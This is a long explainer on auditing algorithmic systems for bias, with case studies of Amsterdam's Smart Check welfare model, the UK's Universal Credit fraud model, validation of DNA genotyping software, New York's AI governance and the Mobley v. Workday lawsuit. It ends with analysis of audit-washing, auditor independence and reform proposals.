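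To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC asked in October 2025 for a small group of experts already active in the committee to complete six of the most delayed drafts, which they did not name. The working groups would still see each draft and comment, and the public enquiry would remain open to everyone. But if the enquiry goes well and the formal vote is skipped, any comments will be dealt with in the next version of the standard. If a disability group pointed out, for example, that a required test leaves out people who use screen readers, providers could still rely on the faulty version for years before a corrected one appeared.

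#### Who can read the text

Most standards cost money. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for the 31 pages of ISO/IEC 42006, and DIN directs readers to its publisher to order the draft on bias. The expense is small for a vendor but a real obstacle for a rejected applicant who wants to know what the vendor had to check. A thorough audit may need several standards that refer to one another, which raises the total price.

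Standards bodies answer that sales pay for producing standards. In a case about four standards, mostly on toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest in seeing them outweighed the objections. The same reasoning should apply to a harmonised standard on bias. It doesn't clearly extend to drafts, which readers' comments could still change. An auditor can reduce the problem by stating each criterion in plain words in the report instead of giving only a clause number.

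#### Who sets the threshold

The published scope of prEN 18283 includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This appears to let the companies that build and use a system decide which bias is unwanted. Suppose one vendor specifies that its hiring tool must have an impact ratio of at least 0.9, and another sets the minimum at 0.6. If the final standard only requires vendors to set a limit and meet it, both tools could conform. The second vendor would also have tested its tool and declared compliance itself, and a regulator who disagreed would have to prove it wrong.

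There are good reasons not to put a single numerical limit in the standard. The four-fifths rule doesn't suit employers of every size, and a limit designed for hiring would make no sense for detecting skin cancer. The standard's scope "includes" this kind of bias, so it may cover other kinds too. Discrimination law still applies, whatever a vendor writes in its specification.

These points justify letting thresholds vary, but not keeping them secret. A standard could let each provider choose its own threshold but require it to publish the threshold, its reasons and the measured result for each group. Until a standard requires this, whoever commissions an audit should first ask for the provider's specification, then have the auditor judge both whether the threshold is defensible and whether the tool meets it.

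## Audits of welfare and forensic systems

Public bodies sometimes choose their own definition of acceptable bias, as the European draft standard may allow vendors to do. Amsterdam chose one for a model that screened welfare applications, and abandoned the model when it didn't meet that definition. The UK's benefits department set a test for a fraud model, got mixed results and kept using the model. People who need welfare can't switch to another provider, so they depend on such tests more than a business's customers do.

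### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. In more than half of these cases, the investigators find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

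Dutch officials had reason to be careful because a scandal over childcare benefits had brought down the national government in 2021. The government had used an algorithm to profile parents and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and others, describes Amsterdam's precautions. The developers chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to individual inputs. They used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode.

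The city also consulted its data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte, and both approved. The Participation Council, a 15-member group that includes welfare recipients, persuaded the city to drop some inputs but still wanted the project stopped. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

#### Who checked the model

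Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how journalists checked the city's own tests of its model. After a public records request in 2023, the city handed over its code, its documentation and several versions of the model. Privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests that the city ran on the real data, returning only totals for each group.

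This arrangement could work for many public systems, but it requires trusting the city, which could have invented the totals. The journalists saw no sign that it had, but they found that the city couldn't recreate its original split of cases into training and test data. An auditor should ask for a saved copy of that split at the start.

#### The measure

Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It therefore compared the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. For the original model, the figures by nationality were:

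| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not need investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare better in the last row and Dutch applicants in the others, the same kind of conflict as in the COMPAS dispute. The city's choice is easy to defend, because a needless investigation harms the person investigated. But its measure depends on the share of each group with nothing to investigate, which in these data was about 40 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 53 percent of Dutch ones. If the model had wrongly flagged 14 percent of all applicants in each group, the city would have recorded no difference between them. Yet a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to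 investigate would have had a 35 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for a Dutch one.

#### Bias before launch, and a repair

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

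The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing people with software. The caseworkers made the opposite mistakes, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To repair the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases that had merited investigation counted less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one. The developers did the reverse for cases that had not merited investigation. This weakened the association in the training data between non-Western nationality and errors.

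On the applications the city already had, this *reweighting* almost eliminated the nationality gap, and internal tests suggested that the model was better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The City of Amsterdam wrote in its public register of algorithms that the model treated people more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the reweighting also widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city missed because it had not checked for bias against parents.

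#### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications, and its flags could now lead to investigations. The bias reversed, with the model 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men and wrongly flagging Dutch nationals more often than others. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, without being noticeably better at finding cases that warranted investigation.

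The model probably flagged too many people because its cut-off suited the training data but was too low for ordinary applicants. The developers had trained it on 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which had found something worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of the people they screened. The city could have raised the cut-off.

Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. The new applicants may have differed from the old ones, or staff may have judged their cases differently, since the city admitted that "worth investigating" was a subjective label. Chance may also have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 144 of 800 women and 118 of 800 men, or 22 percent more women than men, z would be about 1.76, just below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

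Whatever the cause, the repair had equalised one measure, for one characteristic, on one set of past cases. Reweighting can't guarantee the same result for new applicants, and changing the scores to help one group affects the others. After a repair like this, an auditor should treat the model as new and test it on later cases, for every group, before its flags have consequences.

#### The decision to stop

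Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for welfare, ended the pilot in November 2023. The project team had wanted about another year to improve the model, but its manager conceded that the city couldn't say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 paid to Deloitte.

It was reasonable for the city to stop using the model, which had failed on both fairness and efficiency. But that decision returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city's own test had found to be biased. The city has not yet acted on that bias, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

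### The UK's fraud check on benefit advances

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people with low incomes. New claimants wait weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance, which they later repay. Since May 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to score these requests for risk of fraud. It scores about a million requests a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*. If the score is high, DWP holds the payment until a member of staff reviews the request and decides whether to pay.

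DWP audited its own fraud-detection model. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used freedom-of-information law to get a redacted copy of the analysis, which dates from February 2024, 21 months after the model's launch. DWP reported significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but the redactions hid which groups did worse, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. According to Tech Monitor, DWP had not analysed race, sex, sexual orientation, religion, pregnancy, maternity or gender reassignment. DWP nonetheless concluded that it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment.

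Members of Parliament asked for the results, and DWP briefed them privately in June 2025. A month later it published a fuller analysis, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which covers the year to March 2025.

#### Who was over-referred

DWP compared groups in two ways. The first was how often the model referred their requests to staff. The second was how often those referrals were "correct", meaning that staff refused the advance. A value of 1 means the same rate as the comparison group:

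| Group | Compared with | Referred | Referral correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP considers a disparity acceptable if the group the model refers more often is also the group for which its referrals are more often right, because the model may then be finding more fraud where there is more to find. The youngest group meets this test, but claimants aged 55 to 65 don't, since the model referred them nearly three times as often but was right much less often. For claimants over 65, the referral ratio was 49, though they made up only 0.1 percent of the data.

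The figures for non-UK nationals look better than they are. Referrals were about as reliable for them as for UK nationals, but they were referred more than twice as often. The model must therefore have wrongly referred more than twice as large a share of their requests. On the measure Amsterdam used, this gap is far larger than the 30 percent gap that the Dutch developers thought they had to fix.

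DWP's test counts couples as a good outcome because both of their figures are below 1. But the model referred couples 83 percent as often as single claimants, and those referrals uncovered only a fifth as much fraud per request (0.83 × 0.24 = 0.20). That looks like over-referral. An auditor should compare the sizes of the two figures and not only check whether they fall on the same side of 1.

DWP published these ratios without the rates behind them. But the ratio of 49 means that even if the model referred every claimant over 65, it can't have referred more than about 2 percent of those aged 35 to 44.

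#### What nobody could test

Of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) analysed only age in 2025. Claimants don't have to answer questions about the others, and DWP doesn't use the answers unless at least 70 percent of the relevant group respond. It also withdrew the earlier suggestion that its data on couples and illness could stand in for marital status and disability.

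DWP was sensible to refuse to rely on patchy data, but it could have reported a range of possible gaps or had a trusted third party match its records to another source. Better data would make it possible to test DWP's systems for discrimination, so Amnesty International went a little too far when it told MPs that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test. Until DWP gets such data, it has no statistical basis for being unconcerned about race or sex discrimination.

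#### "A human always decides"

DWP instead describes its staff as the ultimate safeguard, because a person reviews every referral and makes the decision. The reviewers don't see the score or know that the model flagged the case, and DWP mixes in some low-risk requests. This is better than most human review, because it gives staff less reason to defer to the software.

A review can stop a wrongful refusal, but it also burdens the claimant. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, points out that people under review have to find and submit extra evidence, and that over-referred groups have to do this disproportionately often. DWP answers that the median delay for approved requests was only one day. A median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, which matters to people who ask for an advance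 because they have run out of money.

Whether the burden is justified depends on what the model achieves. DWP reports that it finds fraud about three times as well as random checks. DWP's most senior official, Peter Schofield, told MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025) that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. DWP doesn't know what the model cost. The number of legitimate claimants whom staff reviewed to find those 7,000 requests is also missing. If half the referrals were correct, staff would have reviewed about 7,000 legitimate claimants, and if one in five were correct, about 28,000.

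#### Later releases

DWP promised in July 2025 to retrain the model and measure the gaps again. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the model was still in use in April 2026. By then, DWP had published an official transparency record for the model, with 17 fields redacted to avoid helping fraudsters. In July 2026, it also sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness in its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (DWP, 2026), which is the place to look for the effects of any retraining.

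In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its own inquiry. According to IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), DWP showed IMA classified information that satisfied it that the model does not use nationality. IMA concluded that EU citizens face no increased risk of disadvantage. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the figure of 2.27, because the model could still be relying on proxies for nationality. EU citizens might do better than other foreigners, but DWP's published figures don't separate the two groups.

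DWP is testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Current reviews rely mostly on simple rules. In 2024–25 they found errors in 20 percent of claims, compared with 24 percent in a random sample, though the random sample's figure included errors as small as 10 pence. Before accepting any disparity the model produces, DWP should check that it finds errors more often than random selection when both use the same definition of an error.

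### DNA software that meets its standard

A crime laboratory may recover a mixture of several people's DNA from an object such as a shoe. *Probabilistic genotyping software* compares the mixture with a suspect's DNA and produces a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed to the mixture than if an unknown person did instead. The ratio is easy to misread. If 10,000 people, including the suspect, were equally likely to have left the DNA before the comparison, a ratio of 1,000 makes the probability that it came from the suspect only about 9 percent.

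The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading products, said in March 2025 that 91 US laboratories used it and that it had featured in more than 690,000 cases worldwide. Before using such software, each laboratory has to run its own tests, called an *internal validation*, partly to find the range of samples for which the software works well enough, such as mixtures of DNA from up to three people. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, judges excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested.

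The 2020 standard ASB 018 sets out what a validation must include. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) treat validations as audits and ask whether following the standard makes them good audits. They had no access to the software or the laboratories, so they worked from five published validation reports, which covered laboratories of different sizes, several years and different software versions. They first checked each report against the standard's formal requirements, then compared the laboratories' work with the standard's aims at five stages, from setting the scope to communicating the results.

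All five reports could count as compliant. Yet the laboratories' work fell short of the standard's aims at every stage, including in these ways:

| Aim of the standard | What the laboratories did |
|---|---|
| Test the whole process, including the people who run it | Mainly measured the software's performance |
| Restrict use where the tests reveal failures | Avoided describing errors as failures, and set no such restrictions |
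| Document the work so that outsiders can evaluate it | Left out details needed to check their claims |

The first gap matters because an analyst has to enter how many people contributed to the mixture, and this estimate strongly affects the ratio. If a laboratory always enters the right number in its tests, but its analysts sometimes mistake four people for three in real cases, the software could do well in every test and its results could still mislead a jury.

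Jin and colleagues blame the standard's wording, which leaves important terms undefined and often requires laboratories only to "address" or "consider" a subject. Laboratories can do that with little or no testing. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the judge counted compliance with such standards in favour of admitting the software's results.

Five reports are a small sample, and the researchers decided for themselves what could count as compliant. They also did not show that the software gives wrong answers. Their evidence does show that compliance can leave open the most important question, which is at what point a laboratory should stop trusting the result. Restricting the software to samples like those it has handled well would prevent some errors without giving up its benefits, so the harm from those errors is unnecessary.

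The study has not yet changed the standard. It recommends that standards specify who must do what and what minimum testing is required, and that people outside the laboratories help write them. A defence lawyer can already ask whether the laboratory tested mixtures like the one in the case, and how often it got them wrong.

### New York's missing inventories

The New York State Comptroller, who also reviewed how New York City enforces its bias-audit law, has audited how the state and the city manage their own AI. These audits cover organisations and their procedures, and do not measure whether any tool is biased.

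The 2025 New York State audit covered January 2019 to November 2024 at four agencies, responsible for older people, prisons, motor vehicles and transport. Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says* summarises the findings. The state had no inventory of the AI its agencies used. Its eight-page AI policy had two sentences on managing bias, and none of the four agencies had regularly checked its tools for bias or accuracy.

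Some of those tools could do serious harm. The prison service used AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls, and its contract with the vendor did not address bias that might lead to unfair investigations. The motor vehicles department had exempted its facial recognition software from AI oversight, although the state's technology office had decided the rules applied. The state had just appointed its first chief AI officer, whose office said she was already working on better rules.

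In 2023 the State Comptroller criticised New York City's "incomplete and ad hoc" approach to AI governance. A follow-up found that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the Comptroller's recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city had defined AI, set up a steering committee and begun assessing risks, but it still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. Agencies report their own tools, and some risk assessments are voluntary.

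The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That may be progress, but the list could still be incomplete. An auditor could check by comparing it with purchasing records, since agencies pay for most software even if they don't think of it as AI. The city was also supposed to open an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026. It has budgeted for six positions, but as of August it had announced nothing more about the office's work.

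### What each method found

| Method | What it found | What it could not find |
|---|---|---|
| Running Smart Check on past applications | Bias against non-Dutch applicants and men | How the repaired model would treat new applicants |
| Using Smart Check on live applications | The reversed bias and the excess of investigations | The cause of the reversal |
| Comparing referrals with staff decisions at DWP | Over-referral of older people and non-UK nationals | Any disparity by race or sex |
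| Comparing DNA validation reports with their standard | Missing limits on the software's use | Whether errors had affected real cases |
| Reviewing New York's procedures | Missing inventories and bias checks | Whether any particular tool is biased |

Only live use revealed that Smart Check's bias had reversed and that its cut-off was too low. DWP's published figures also come from live use, so they can't show whether a trial like Amsterdam's would have revealed the same gaps before anyone's payment was delayed.

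A welfare investigator can usually find out whether an application was correct, so auditors can check a welfare system against its live results. In a criminal case, nobody knows for certain whose DNA is in the sample, so a laboratory has to find the limits of its DNA software beforehand by testing it on mixtures the laboratory has made itself. A vague validation standard is therefore more dangerous for DNA software than for a welfare system.

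Amsterdam and DWP also differed in how large a gap they would accept. DWP describes a ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 as "not notable". The gap between women and men in Amsterdam's pilot was 1.22, which is within that range, but the city still stopped. DWP continued with ratios of 2.27 and 2.80. The ratios measure slightly different things, wrongful flags in Amsterdam and all referrals in the UK, but the responses still differed sharply. Smart Check's developers knew before the pilot that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias. DWP decided after seeing the results that its model was "reasonable and proportionate". Whoever commissions an audit should write down in advance which result would stop the system.

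## When an audit gives false assurance

A rule about when to stop a system protects people only if the audit can find the problem. An audit can be correct in every detail and still mislead its readers, for example if the company chose an easy question or has since replaced the model. *Audit-washing* means using a weak or narrow audit, deliberately or not, to suggest that a system is sound. Jin and colleagues, who studied the DNA software, argue that a badly designed standard can contribute to audit-washing by lending credibility to any audit that complies.

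### Six common problems

| Problem | Warning sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company chose the scope | Its advertising covers more products or uses than the audit did | The auditor chooses from a full list of tools and complaints, and reports what the company refused |
| Someone picked a favourable measure or sample | The report gives one measure or period and no reason for it | The auditor lodges the measure, groups and dates with an outsider before seeing any data |
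| The auditor depends on the client for income | The report doesn't mention fees or other work for the client | The auditor discloses all fees and sells the client nothing else |
| The results are private | The company quotes an audit that nobody else can read | The contract lets the auditor publish whatever the result |
| The system has changed | The report has no version number, or predates the latest release | The audit expires on a set date, and the auditor repeats a fixed set of tests after each update |
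| Nobody has to act on the findings | The recommendations have no names or deadlines | A named person must respond by a set date, and the auditor tests again |

The HireVue audit illustrates the problem with scope. According to Birhane and colleagues, HireVue commissioned the audit and decided what it would cover, and critics found the result too general to support any specific demand. HireVue later said it would stop analysing candidates' faces, but only after the privacy group EPIC had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, and that complaint may have mattered more than the audit.

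A company that can choose which measure to report is more likely to have a pass to show. Suppose a tool has an even chance of passing any one reasonable test. If the company can run five unrelated tests and publish the best result, it has a 97 percent chance of at least one pass. Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but readers would still see what looks like an ordinary pass. A company could get the same advantage by hiring several auditors and publishing the most favourable audit. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A public list that records each audit before it begins would also show which audits were never published.

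*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) rates auditors' independence on a scale, whereas most discussions treat an auditor as either independent or not. People who review their own work score 0, and another team under the same managers scores 1. An outside firm paid by the audited company scores 2, and the paper places most "third-party" audits of algorithms at this level. To score 3, an auditor must be appointed and paid by someone else and have enforceable rights of access. A firm that scores 2 may do excellent work, but readers have to take more of it on trust.

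### Is this the system in use?

A company could show auditors a different system from the one it uses on the public. The main safeguard is to check whether the audited system reproduces past decisions. The auditor picks applications at random from the decision logs, without telling the company in advance which dates they will come from, and has the audited system score them again. If 5 percent of all logged decisions would come out differently, a sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. A language model's answers can change even between identical runs, so changed decisions suggest a different system only if they are more frequent than that normal variation.

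This comparison is reliable only if the logs are. Ghanem and Al-Bander rank evidence by who could have altered it. The weakest is a system's own account of what it did. Logs that the vendor controls are somewhat better. Logs are stronger still if the company sends an outsider a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the log afterwards. The strongest records come from secure hardware that authenticates them as the software runs, so that nobody can invent them beforehand.

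A log that nobody has altered can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification company that monitored 3,413 web addresses and excluded 82 because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, the reading had stopped exactly at the instrument's size limit. A fingerprint of a partial reading would still be valid. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each record to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what was left out and why. In a hiring audit, the auditor can compare the number of log entries with the number of confirmation emails that applicants received. If the employer has agreed to such tests in general, the auditor can also submit a few unannounced test applications and check that each one appears in the log.

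### Auditors with the same blind spots

Some auditors now use AI agents to do part of the checking. If an agent runs on the same family of models as the system it checks, both may miss the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from statistics to describe this:

chance that both miss a fault = ab + ρ√[a(1 − a)b(1 − b)]

Here *a* is the share of faults that the company misses, *b* is the share that the auditor misses, and ρ measures how much they tend to miss the same faults. If ρ is zero, their misses are unrelated.

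The audit-risk example in the section on standards, where the chance of wrongly approving a tool was 5 percent, assumed that the company's misses and the auditor's were unrelated. If their correlation, ρ, is 0.5 instead, the chance is about 10 percent, although neither has become less careful. Hiring more auditors of the same kind doesn't help much. With *n* of them, the effective number of independent opinions is n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. When ρ is 0.5, five auditors provide fewer than two independent opinions, and no number of them provides more than two.

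Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent, with a human team and a second agent from the same model family, would reveal only 5.9 percent of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure is an illustration rather than a measurement, because they assumed the key values, including that 90 percent of the second agent's misses have a shared cause. A bias audit should therefore repeat its important checks with a method that doesn't rely on a language model, such as counting outcomes by group.

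### What auditors say about their profession

The fullest survey of the profession is from 2022. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Sasha Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 438 people at 189 organisations involved in AI auditing. They received 152 survey answers, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit, and interviewed 10 leading figures. Not everyone answered every question, but the main findings were:

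- 80 percent of auditors had recommended changes that the audited party did not make.
- 65 percent said audited parties would not commit to fixing problems within a set time.
- Only 7 percent used a standardised framework and set of tools.
- 82 percent agreed in principle with publishing results or some documentation. But when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven provided any documentation and four provided results.
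- 41 percent said it was critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, but only two auditors linked to evidence of having done so.

The first figure means that most auditors had seen a client ignore some of their advice. It doesn't show what share of recommendations clients ignore. The sample is small and mostly American, and it predates New York City's audit requirement. The interviews help explain the figures. Several people said that companies avoid audits because a written finding could be used against them in court, or because they would then have to fix the problem.

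To find out what audits achieve, Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audits from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from journalism, campaign groups, government, law firms, consultancies and companies. The academic studies rarely demanded a specific change. Among those that examined a product or model, 32.5 percent mentioned bias in their summaries and 14 percent mentioned accountability.

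Journalists had the most impact. Their investigations contributed to a US government settlement that made Facebook stop using a special audience tool for housing advertisements. They also helped end the use of a liver-transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Campaigning lawyers at Foxglove, a British non-profit, helped reverse the use of an algorithm to grade school exams. The effects of consultants' audits were mostly unclear, partly because much of their work is confidential.

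The comparison is skewed in favor of journalism, because Birhane and colleagues examined two of the best-known newsrooms but hundreds of academic papers, including obscure ones. Their more useful finding is that audits achieve more when auditors name a particular product and ask for a particular change.

Newer research suggests that many of these problems remain. Davis and colleagues found that standards are still rare in work on auditing how AI components fit together. In New York City, few employers publish the audits the law requires, and many of the published audits are incomplete. Brundage and colleagues report that companies building the most capable models can still strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of audits that use confidential information. These studies cover different kinds of audit, so they can't show whether the profession as a whole has improved since 2022.

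### Does publishing the results change anything?

The best evidence that publicity matters comes from facial recognition. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the *Gender Shades* test and found that all three companies named in the original had released better versions within seven months. It also tested Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not named, and their error rates on darker-skinned women were still high. The first three companies might have been planning updates anyway, but the contrast suggests that publicity played a part.

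A later test adds to this evidence. In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, ran photographs of 80 celebrities through products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai. By then, public audits had examined how well Microsoft and Amazon classified gender, but nobody had publicly audited Clarifai. This was the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups for which each product did best and worst:

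| | Classifying gender | Estimating age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.5 |
| Amazon | 0.5 | 29.1 |
| Clarifai | 19.1 | 11.2 |

Amazon's gap in classifying gender had almost disappeared within a year of the audit that named the company. The later test used different photographs, so the results aren't directly comparable, and its celebrity subjects may be easier to classify. But the new photographs could still reveal a large disparity, as they did for Clarifai.

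The age results are less encouraging. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the tasks on which outsiders have publicly tested them. The figures for Microsoft and Amazon fit this explanation, although there was no earlier age test to compare them with. Age is also harder to judge, and Amazon's product was right only 58 percent of the time even with an eight-year margin. Clarifai's product had a smaller gap but was right only 55 percent of the time overall, so the smaller gap isn't a sign of quality.

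*Two-Face* (2021) cites several follow-up audits that still found disparities, with results that varied over time. An auditor who returns to a system should therefore keep some of the test inputs secret and add tasks that nobody has tested before. Raji and colleagues also warn against treating a good result as approval of the task itself. Software that sorts everyone into men and women, for example, can harm transgender people even if its error rates are equal across skin types.

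### What a lawsuit can reveal

A court can order a company to hand over records that no journalist could get. *Mobley v. Workday*, the most prominent case about hiring software, shows how slow this can be:

- **May 2025:** The court let applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim as a group. Derek Mobley had met what Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls a "low bar", and more than 15,000 people have since joined.
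- **June 2026:** Judge Rita Lin ruled that applicants outside California can use that state's law, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she also kept a claim that the software rejects people because of proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.
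- **July 2026:** Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling that allows disparate-impact claims under age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.
- **September 2026:** The plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action, BIN 1340 reports.
- **November 2026:** Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the age group.

The current dispute is about whether so many applicants have enough in common to sue together. The case concerns three features: one compares a résumé with a job posting, one measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and one finds past applicants for recruiters. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Workday argues that two different companies built these features using different data, and that each customer decides whether and how to use them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored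 most of the 15,000 people.

An auditor would have to deal with the same differences between employers, and Workday is right that a single average across all of them would mean little. But a large study is still possible, since Bommasani and colleagues tested the pymetrics software one position at a time across 156 employers. Someone with Workday's logs could first identify which applicants each feature scored, then compare groups within each job. Applicants' ages would have to come from another source.

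Lawsuits are a useful backup for audits but a poor replacement. After almost four years, no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates, and the hearing on March 9, 2027 is only about whether the applicants can sue as groups. If they can't, each would have to pursue a separate claim, which few could afford. Even if the case produces good evidence, the public may never see it, because companies often settle lawsuits and keep their records confidential.

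### Lessons from accountants

Companies have long paid the accountants who check their books, and investors still rely on the results. This arrangement has sometimes failed badly. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and creating a board, the PCAOB, to inspect audit firms.

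Those reforms didn't prevent similar failures elsewhere. EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for years before Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. The Financial Times reported that for part of that time, EY had relied on documents from a trustee instead of asking the bank directly. The newspaper had questioned the accounts long before Wirecard collapsed, and Germany's financial regulator had responded with a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists.

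These cases help in judging the main proposals for AI audits.

*Accreditation* can exclude incompetent auditors, but Andersen and EY were both licensed. In the 2022 survey, respondents ranked accreditation among the three least important of 13 possible reforms. It would be more useful if someone also rechecked a sample of audits and could withdraw an auditor's licence. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with such powers, modelled on the PCAOB. The ISO/IEC 42006 standard doesn't fill this gap, since it covers bodies that certify management systems.

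*Payment through a regulator or common fund* deals directly with the conflict of interest. The best evidence for it comes from an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, whose readings others might recheck. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the payment method. Bias also has no agreed limit that an inspector can check with an instrument. Even so, this seems the most promising reform for legally required audits, because a regulator can assign the auditors, though it is harder to apply to voluntary ones.

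Mandatory publication has wide support, but survey respondents disagreed about how much to publish. Forty-two percent wanted the full code, methods and results made public, and 39 percent wanted only the main figures. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. The company could correct factual errors but not change the conclusions. Publication also needs a public register like the one proposed for New York City.

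*Protection for outside researchers* would help people whom companies can't choose or pay. A journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the biggest obstacle was probably legal. Automated data collection can violate a website's terms of use, which prosecutors might treat as a crime under US computer-fraud law. In 2020 a federal court ruled that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate that law, but courts are divided. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for researchers who act in good faith and follow good practice. This would cost little, and the Wirecard case shows why it matters.

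Liability would make auditors pay for careless work. Investors in the United States can already sue an auditor who certified false figures for a share offering. An applicant rejected by an audited AI system would have a harder case, because she would have to show that a better audit would have changed the decision. Auditors facing large claims might charge more or write opinions too narrow to be useful. It may be best to hold auditors liable for making false statements about what they tested or ignoring evidence they had, but not for every disparity they miss.

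### A checklist for reading an audit report

Someone short of time should first check which version of the system and which data the audit used, because even an audit done honestly is little use if it examined a different system or different applicants.

| Question | What the report should state | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the audit? | The auditors' names, their expertise and any past work for the company | Treat it as the company's own account |
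| Who paid? | The source of the fee, any other services sold to the client, and who could block publication | Assume that the client paid and could have blocked it |
| Which version? | The model, its settings, the dates covered and any changes since | Don't apply the findings to today's system |
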